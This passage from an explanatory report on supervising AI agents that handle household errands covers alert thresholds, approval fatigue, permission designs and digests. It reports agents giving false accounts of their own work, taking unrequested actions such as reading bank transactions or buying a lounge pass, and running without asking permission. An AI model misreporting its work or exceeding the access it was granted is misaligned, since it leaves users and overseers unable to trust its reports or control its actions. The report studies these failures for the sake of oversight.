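Checking more often helps only if each check has a new chance of finding a problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, many of the programmers' extra checks couldn't have revealed the hidden defect, so repeating them wouldn't have helped. Similarly, Helen could read her digest ten times without finding a message that her agent left out.

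### A deadline breaks the formula

The formula adds the same penalty for every day of delay, but for many of Helen's messages the harm isn't constant. Not knowing about the school's early closing does her no harm until noon on Thursday. After that, she has missed it and further delay hardly matters.

Suppose that every unreported event comes with two days' warning and that Helen loses five hours each time she misses one. If she checks every 3.2 days, the interval the formula gives, she will be too late for about 37% of them (1 − 2/3.2, using the unrounded interval). Checking every two days would let her catch them all in time, so checking more often would only waste time.

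With one such event every 50 days, she loses 2.5 minutes a day if she checks every two days. If she checks every 3.2 days, she loses 3.8 minutes a day, most of it from missed deadlines. If missing an event set her back only one hour, she would do best never to check, because she would lose an average of 1.2 minutes a day to missed events. With a single fixed deadline, therefore, the best choice is either to check just often enough to meet it or not to check at all.

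Real deadlines vary, and some are very short. The school might close at two hours' notice because of a burst pipe, so Helen would have to check every two hours to be sure of finding out in time. She depends on her agent to interrupt her for events like that.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a rule developed at Microsoft for when software should interrupt someone. In its simplest form, software should alert a person when the probability that a message matters, multiplied by the loss from waiting, is greater than the loss from the interruption. If an interruption would take 2 minutes of Helen's time and she would lose 40 minutes by waiting when the message matters, the threshold is 2/40, or 5%. Her agent should therefore interrupt her even for a message that has only a 10% chance of mattering.

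The loss from waiting depends on when she would have seen the message anyway. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between a person's own unprompted looks the inspection interval. At 50 minutes of trouble for each day's delay, the threshold changes a great deal:

| Time until Helen would look anyway | Loss from waiting, if the message matters | Alert her if the chance that it matters is above |
|---|---|---|
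| 1 hour | 2.1 minutes | 96% |
| 19 hours | 40 minutes | 5% |
| 3.2 days | 158 minutes | 1.3% |

So the less often Helen checks, the more readily her agent should interrupt her. An agent set up for someone who reads their mail every hour would interrupt far too rarely for someone who has stopped reading it.

How much an interruption disrupts a person also depends on what they are doing. Horvitz and colleagues designed software that used a person's calendar, typing, mouse movements and office sounds to estimate this. If Helen is in a meeting and would lose 10 minutes to an interruption, the threshold rises from 5% to 25%.

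Their rule also gives a reason to group messages. Suppose three messages each have a 2% chance of mattering, so each has an expected loss of 0.8 minutes. None justifies a 2-minute interruption alone, but their combined expected loss of 2.4 minutes justifies one alert if it takes no longer to read. Horvitz and colleagues caution that a longer alert is more distracting, and that adding up the values overstates the benefit when several messages are about the same thing. Sending messages in batches also reduced stress in the phone experiment by Fitz and colleagues.

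Horvitz and colleagues tested how well their software could judge urgency. One of them rated 200 emails from 1 to 100, and the software's estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.9. This is a strong result for 1999, but it covers only one person's mail over three days. Microsoft employees were also trying out a version of the system, but the paper gives no figures on whether they missed fewer important emails.

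### One important message in 200

In another test, the software sorted 250 urgent and 250 less urgent emails that a user had picked from a large inbox. An ordinary inbox is rarely so evenly split, and the balance greatly affects how useful the alerts are.

Suppose only one of Helen's 200 daily messages is important, and her agent's filter correctly classifies 95% of important messages and 95% of unimportant ones. Each day, it sends an average of 0.95 correct alerts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 199 messages, or about 10. Only about 9% of her roughly 11 daily alerts matter, and the agent misses an important message every 20 days on average. On an evenly balanced test like the one at Microsoft, 95% of the same filter's alerts would be correct.

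For half of Helen's alerts to matter, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in 200 unimportant messages while still catching 95% of the important ones.

Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as reading a radar screen, separates two reasons why a detector makes mistakes. It may be bad at telling important signals from the background, or its threshold for reporting them may be too high or too low. Changing the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. To reduce both, the detector has to get better at telling signals from the background. Horvitz and colleagues plotted how often their software made each kind of mistake at different thresholds.

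Helen's 11 alerts may still be worth having. The average alert has a 9% chance of mattering, which is above the 5% threshold. Each one takes 2 minutes of her time and saves an average of 3.5, so she saves about 16 minutes a day overall. But this assumes that she reads the tenth false alarm as carefully as the first. If she starts to skim and overlooks half of the alerts that matter, each alert saves her an average of only 1.7 minutes and is no longer worth the interruption.

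### How many agents can one person supervise?

Helen may eventually have several agents, each working on a different errand. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can supervise, called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on how long a robot can work acceptably while its operator ignores it (neglect time) and how much effort the operator needs to get it going again, usually measured as interaction time:

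fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each of Helen's agents can work for 60 minutes before needing 5 minutes of her time, she can look after 12 others while one is working. She could therefore manage 13 in total, but she would be busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Keeping Helen below that level would limit her to nine agents.

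The estimate also assumes that Helen responds immediately. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine waits because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If Helen's agents wait 10 minutes on average, the calculation becomes 60/(5 + 10) + 1, and the estimate falls from 13 to 5.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drone missions, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could manage by up to 67%, mostly because of delays when operators hadn't noticed a problem. Even when the drones were highly automated and people dealt only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell treat their corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a person can manage.

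Experiments show other problems with the estimate. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people race to find targets in a maze with up to 18 simulated robots. On average, people kept 1.5 robots active at once when using the simplest kind, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots was 9.1. Olsen and Wood had first measured how long a robot could run by itself, but this overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because they stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot.

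Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues add in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the estimate ignores false alarms, which take up an operator's time without improving anything.

Programmers already supervise several AI agents at once, though fewer than the simple estimate might suggest. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who regularly did this. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most worked with two to four. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". In a separate test, a tool for keeping track of agents let 16 developers supervise about one more agent at peak and finish short tasks faster, but they did not feel significantly more in control.

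The fan-out is least useful for silent failures. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, so the researchers could time how long each robot had been working. An agent that has misunderstood the landlord's letter may keep answering him for weeks. Its neglect time would look very long because nobody had noticed the problem.

### Testing when agents speak

Researchers have been testing since at least 2024 whether AI agents can choose good moments to interrupt. The tests usually count both unnecessary interruptions and missed chances to help, but the definition of a good moment varies from test to test.

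*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 hours of computer activity, mostly from students, divided into 28,528 events. About a quarter of these involved someone using an AI model. Agents had to predict from earlier activity when the person would want help, and they did this better when they had a longer history to work from.

The students' real requests came in bursts separated by long gaps, scoring 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean more clustering. An AI model given the same possible moments and asked to decide when to seek help scored only 0.17. Tests that use AI models in place of people may therefore get the timing wrong. Also, a student who asks a chatbot for help may not have wanted an agent to interrupt a minute earlier.

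There may also be more than one good moment to interrupt. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses unscripted group chats and asks the participants when an AI should have spoken. It allows for several right moments and treats lasting disagreement between participants as a real difference in preferences. This seems sensible for a household too, since Helen and her husband may want to hear about different things.

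*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of limiting agents to a few questions. Eight AI models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers measured the burden on the user by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or not worth asking. With no limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per task.

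| Most questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Points lost on the task (of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of their total score under these limits, but that figure overstates how well the limits worked, because agents could earn much of the score without asking anything. With only one question allowed, they lost half of what asking could add to the score.

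Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. A rule that weighed the expected value of each question against the burden it would impose, much like the one from Horvitz and colleagues, did not reduce the burden at all. In a follow-up with three models, the researchers combined this rule with the fixed limits. The agents asked as often as they did with the limits alone, but chose less valuable questions and scored 4.6 points lower for the same burden. This was only one version of an expected-value rule, so a better one might succeed. But the result shows that a sound rule can work poorly when an AI model has to estimate the values.

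Some models gained much more from asking questions than others. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Better models may therefore reduce this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at questions the agents should have asked but didn't. In the shopping tasks, the simulated user held back an average of seven requirements, such as a price limit. The agents learned only 31% of these requirements, even with no limit on questions. A user who saw only the questions could not have known this. Real people might volunteer more than the simulated users did, so the figure may not apply to them.

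When several agents share one person, answering one makes the others wait, so deciding separately whether each should interrupt isn't enough. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) built a mathematical model in which each agent can search for missing information, ask the person for it, or get on with other work. They proved that no method of ranking questions one agent at a time is always best. Their own method compares pairs of tasks, and in simulations its losses were 18–31% lower on average than those of three common rules.

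Their model also shows why an agent shouldn't search forever before asking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Helen's old emails contain the date her lease ends, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next has a 17% chance, and after two failures, 10%. At some point it becomes better to ask her. But Wang and colleagues assume that the agents know these probabilities, and leave cases where they don't to future research.

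### When nobody knows the numbers

The main objection to all these rules is that Helen doesn't know the numbers either. This matters less for checking than it might seem, because a moderately wrong interval wastes little time. If the best interval is one day and she loses 10 minutes a day with it, she would lose 12.5 by checking either twice a day or every two days. She could be wrong about the harm from delay by a factor of four and lose only 25% more time than necessary.

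Unreported events are rare, so their rate is harder to estimate. If her agent leaves out something important every 50 days on average, and she tests it by reading all her mail for two weeks, she has about a 75% chance of finding no omissions. Even finding none in 50 days would be statistically compatible with an average of about three omissions every 50 days.

The missed events may also be unusually harmful. The calculation for an agent that reports 90% of important events depended on the remaining 10% being no worse than the rest. But an agent probably catches the familiar ones, such as a bill from the usual company, and misses the unfamiliar ones. If each day's delay in handling the missed events does ten times as much harm, k rises from 50 to 500 minutes while r falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The two changes cancel out, so Helen should check every day, as she did before she had an agent.

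Two systems with similar average accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system was better at identifying which of its answers were doubtful.

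Interruptions depend even more on the agent's own judgment. Suppose a company unknown to Helen's agent takes over her building and emails her new instructions for paying the rent. The agent classifies the email as almost certainly a scam and gives it a 1% chance of mattering. That is below the 5% threshold, so it doesn't tell her, and it still wouldn't if the threshold were 2%. Helen would have recognised the company's name, because a notice about it has been in the hallway for a week.

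## Which designs keep people informed without constant watching?

The most promising designs ask people only about risky steps and show them recorded evidence of what each step would do. In tests, people using them stopped somewhat more of an agent's bad actions or felt more in control, but they still let many through. No test found so far covers an event that an agent saw but didn't report, like the email about Helen's new rent arrangements that her agent took for a scam.

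### Before the task: plans, instructions and trial runs

In co-planning, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the person edits or accepts the list before the agent acts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that works this way. Its designers expected that people could watch the agent less closely after agreeing on a plan.

Tests of co-planning have had mixed results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

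Three of the six plans were flawed, and many participants trusted them anyway. One plan put two transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. When people could edit that plan, the success rate rose from zero to just over 10%. But people also made good plans worse. On one task with a perfect plan, the success rate fell from about 92% to 78% when people could edit it.

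In a travel task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, even though the plan was correct. Only 3–6% of people succeeded if they couldn't correct individual steps, compared with 22–23% of those who could. Across all six tasks, however, involving people in planning or execution didn't significantly change the success rate, and people found the work more demanding when they were involved in both. Newer agents probably write better plans, but people would then have to look for rarer mistakes.

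Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people do one spreadsheet task with a planning agent and another with an agent that started work immediately. The planning agent first asked people about what they wanted, and they answered 88 of its 99 questions. With the planning agent, people needed fewer rounds of corrections afterwards (1.4 against 2.2), but they took longer overall (10.4 minutes against 8.8) and ended up with similar spreadsheets.

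Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw. Two edited the plan directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. The agent's questions seem to have helped more than the plan, which suggests that Helen's agent should ask what she cares about before it shows her a list of steps.

People can also mistake a plan for proof that the agent did the work. *Waypoint* (2026) cites interviews in which experienced developers sometimes assumed that an agent had followed its plan, so they didn't check its code. They also rarely watched it work. The same paper cites a system in which engineers approved 82% of plans. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single permission requests, so people may think harder about a plan than about one step.

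A person can also give the agent instructions and limits in advance. Passi and Singh call this steering in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing agents on ordinary tasks in a computational biology lab. The lab team debated how much to tell an agent beforehand, because short instructions left it to guess the method, while detailed ones could give away the solution and make the test meaningless. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones.

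Helen faces a similar choice. She can tell her agent to report any change in school hours, but she can't list every surprise in advance. Instructions were still the most common longer-term fix proposed by participants in the *Babysitting AI Agents* survey, making up 36% of the total. But an agent can lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's did.

*Babysitting AI Agents* also proposes trial runs, in which the agent previews a whole task before doing it, but does not test them. The nearest thing to a test comes from the study by Kumar and colleagues, in which a button ran the first few steps of a plan and then stopped so that the person could look at the result. Six of the 24 participants used it.

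A useful trial for Helen would be to run the agent on last month's mail, without letting it reply, and see which messages it would have ignored. Lucca did roughly this with his 231 emails. The trial takes an evening or more and reveals only mistakes about mail that has already arrived.

A plan for watching somebody's affairs would have to differ from a plan for booking a flight, because it has no last step. It could list what the agent will read and what it can't see. If Helen's agent told her at the start that it had no access to the school's app, she would know to check the app herself. None of these studies tested such a plan.

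### Asking permission, and approval fatigue

During a task, the usual safeguard is for the agent to ask for approval before any step that spends money, sends a message or is hard to undo. This helps only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic later published a figure of 97%.

Most of those approvals were probably right, but users also describe approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The researchers warn that people may keep approving because they are tired or in a hurry, not because they trust the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, agents were running without asking, in some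 cases because asking would have meant hundreds of requests per session.

More requests can therefore mean less oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Helen's agent takes 100 actions a week and that two would be harmful, both among the 20 that send something or spend money. If the agent asks only about those 20, she reads each request properly and catches 80% of the harmful ones, or 1.6 a week. If it also asks about the 80 safe actions, she starts to skim and catches 30%, or 0.6 a week.

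Companies have responded by letting agents take routine actions without asking and having another AI model review the riskier ones. People get fewer approval requests, but they depend on a model that lets some dangerous actions through.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking permission. The 113 participants, who lived in the United States and did not work in software, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of mail, calendar and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

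One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user for a decision. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
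|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on everything | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI model passes on the doubtful ones | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including the rules |

People who decided on every action blocked the most, which seems to contradict the example of Helen's 100 actions. But they made only 18 decisions and spent about eight seconds on each. The experiment was too short to show what happens after a month.

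The rules did surprisingly badly. People chose "ask" for 81% of them, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 were automatic under an "allow" rule. Perhaps people felt that having rules already protected them. They rated their control no differently than the other groups did.

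Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well appreciate. It is more worrying that 17 of the 23 people who had chosen "ask" for private information let the assistant read private messages.

### Handing back control only when something looks risky

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people feel about different amounts of control and whether they notice problems. In the study, 450 people in the United States used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either in a work meeting or in a family discussion about a trip. The other people in the chat were simulated, but participants supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others to know.

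The experiment had nine versions, with 50 people in each. The agent could use all of a participant's information, only the non-sensitive information, or none. It also had one of three levels of autonomy: it asked before sending each message, sent every message without asking, or asked only when a second AI model detected something sensitive.

When the agent had access to everything, people worried less about privacy and trusted it more if it asked only about detected risks than if it asked about every message. The differences were 0.79 points for privacy concern and 0.49 points for trust, on seven-point scales. People also felt more in control, even though they had fewer messages to approve. Full autonomy worried them about as much as having to approve everything. The advantage of asking only about risks disappeared when the agent had no personal information to leak.

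The evidence that people also noticed more is much weaker. With full access, 68% of people whose agent asked only about detected risks recognised that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those whose agent asked every time and 58% of those whose agent never asked. Each version had 50 people, so the percentages represent 34, 31 and 29 people, and chance could easily explain the differences.

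The design also depends on its detector. Of the 750 messages from agents with full access, 377 leaked something, and the detector missed 61 of these (16%). In the version that relied on the detector to decide when to ask, the detector missed 24 leaks in 250 messages, so those messages went out without anyone's approval, affecting 21 of the 50 people.

Across all three levels of autonomy, people who had at least one missed leak trusted the agent 0.58 points less on the seven-point scale. The misses may not have caused the lower trust, because the researchers didn't assign them at random, and these people may have had more leaks in total.

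A more sensitive detector would catch more leaks but interrupt more often. Zhang and colleagues later tried other AI models as detectors on all 2,250 messages in the experiment. GPT-5.5 missed only seven leaks but raised 106 false alarms, compared with three from the original detector. They did not test how people would react to that many unnecessary requests.

### What a request should show

Even someone who reads every request may not have enough information to decide. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, but the agent made its mistake earlier, when it created the file.

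Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better request for approval would help. Each of 80 volunteers decided whether to approve 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The fullest request repeated the original instruction, stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, and linked that statement to the steps behind it. It was based on recorded events, not the agent's own account. It contained the same facts as a plain chronological log but grouped the relevant ones.

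| What the request showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The benefit of showing more information is clearer than the benefit of arranging it well. After adjustment, people who saw the arranged version approved about 8 percentage points fewer bad actions than those who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the arranged version was no better, and both groups approved 7 of 30 bad actions.

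Even with the best kind of request, people let through about a quarter of the bad actions, although half the actions they saw were bad and reviewing was their only job. Helen would see far fewer bad actions and have other things to do. At 33 seconds each, ten requests a day would take her five and a half minutes, about twice as long as plain ones. She could spend that long reviewing payments and letters to her landlord, but probably not every calendar entry.

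Some designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking them what they would do before showing them the AI's suggestion. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests them as an option for future studies of agents.

Hossain and colleagues' request is a mild version because it describes what an action would do and leaves the person to judge whether the instructions allow it. Yan had people set rules before the agent started. This also made them think in advance, but they blocked fewer unrequested actions. Thinking about a general category of action may not help much with a particular request that sounds useful.

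### Following progress without reading every step

Most agents report progress as a running list of actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* proposes grouping the actions by what the person asked for. Under "return the shoes", Helen would see that the agent had printed the label and was waiting for the courier. She could notice that a refund was late without reading how the agent had filled in the shop's form.

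In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed errors when they had the usual list and summary of an agent's steps. The researchers built a display that connected the steps to the task's requirements, so that people could find the relevant details. The display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the green checkmarks beside the requirements caused this, since the display sometimes ticked one that the agent hadn't met.

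Passi and Singh suggest choosing a few signs that would reveal a serious problem while there is still time to act. At the biology lab, an agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. They should move in turn, so if the two lines didn't alternate, the agent was probably using the wrong data. The check took moments, but it could miss some errors, such as one that shifted every label by one video frame, because the plot would still look normal.

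A household agent could offer similar signs. A digest could show last month's internet bill beside this month's, so Helen would notice the $15 increase. It could also show that nothing had arrived from the school for three weeks, which might make her wonder whether the school had moved its announcements to an app.

### After the task: digests, logs and evidence

Digests take little time to read, and people who got their phone notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed. But urgent matters can't wait for a morning digest. A separate message works well for those when the problem is clear, as with the overdraft alerts. Otherwise, the agent has to apply a threshold like the 5% worked out for Helen.

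A digest could list the messages the agent set aside. Reading a few at random would not help much, because if one of 190 ignored messages matters, a random ten have only about a 5% chance of including it. Skimming all 190 sender names and subject lines would give her a better chance, but it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and she could still miss the school's notice, which was in the fourth paragraph of a newsletter.

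A full log keeps the details that a digest omits, but it can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. Developers seem to deal with long logs by checking only a sample. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who checked parts of an agent's work and relied on rules of thumb for the rest.

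Search makes a log more useful, but only to someone who knows what to look for. If the landlord's fourth letter reaches Helen, she can search for his name and read how her agent answered the first three. But she has no reason to search for a change in school hours that she hasn't heard about.

The lab also found a mistake that came to light only when the team checked how an agent had reached its result. The agent was supposed to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the lab's test.

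This case is good evidence that a correct result can hide a bad method, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the fieldwork covers only a few cases from a team whose job was to test agents. Passi also helped write the position paper on oversight and the radiation study discussed earlier. For many of Helen's errands, only the result matters. If the rent arrives on time, she doesn't need to know which buttons the agent pressed, but a method that worked by luck could fail next month.

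Agents' reports on their own work are unreliable, and some in the document reviews and customer-service tests were false. Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanation of its steps can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends screenshots or short video replays in place of the agent's report, though the researchers did not test whether these help. For Helen's rent, the best evidence would be the bank's payment record, which takes seconds to read.

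### Why smart-glasses users went back to a screen

Spoken reports take even less attention than a written digest. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to smart glasses with a camera, microphone and speaker. Four of the researchers used the glasses in their daily lives for an average of about 14 days each and made 555 spoken requests. They listened to summaries of unread mail while brushing their teeth or walking, and told the agent what to archive. Waiting for the agent to finish a task bothered them less than it did on a phone because they could do other things in the meantime.

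They still used a screen to check purchases and emails to important contacts. They also had trouble telling whether a task was still running or had silently failed. A short "still working" message would help, but it would add one more interruption.

In a separate laboratory study, 12 people completed 85% of their tasks with the glasses and agent, compared with 98% when the glasses only answered questions and people did the rest themselves. The difference could be chance, but one participant said "you will always have to double check". The four daily users had built the system, so they probably knew better than most people when not to trust it. Even so, they used the glasses for small matters and a screen when mistakes would have serious consequences.

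### What current agents do by default

Most current agents ask permission in some form. OpenAI promised in 2025 that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask before "actions of consequence". Passi and Singh criticise that promise for treating the user as the safety mechanism. Muse and Dots also ask first, but OpenClaw did not in the student study.

Permission requests often contain little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus gave no context by default when they asked whether to allow an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to answering repeated requests was often an AI reviewer over which users had little or no control. Both papers date from the first half or summer of 2026, and the products change quickly.

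These defaults cover what an agent does, which is also what researchers have mostly tested. In the table, "detection" means a study measured whether people noticed errors or stopped bad actions, and "anxiety" means it measured worry.

| Design | Way of missing an event it could address | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown in advance | Agent never detects the event, if the plan lists what it can't see | Detection, for flawed plans only |
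| Trial run on old mail | Agent judges the event unimportant | Neither |
| Permission before consequential steps | None; it covers the agent's own actions | Detection |
| Control handed back only on detected risk | None; it covers the agent's own actions | Detection, and worry about privacy |
| Request showing recorded consequences | None; it covers the agent's own actions | Detection |
| Progress grouped by goal | Person doesn't take in the report | Detection, with a similar display |
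| Note that a usual sender has gone quiet | Agent never detects the event | Neither |
| Digest at set times | Person doesn't take in the report | Anxiety, with phone notifications only |
| Searchable log that includes ignored messages | Agent judges the event unimportant | Neither |
| Screenshots, replays or bank records afterwards | None; they reveal silent failures | Neither |
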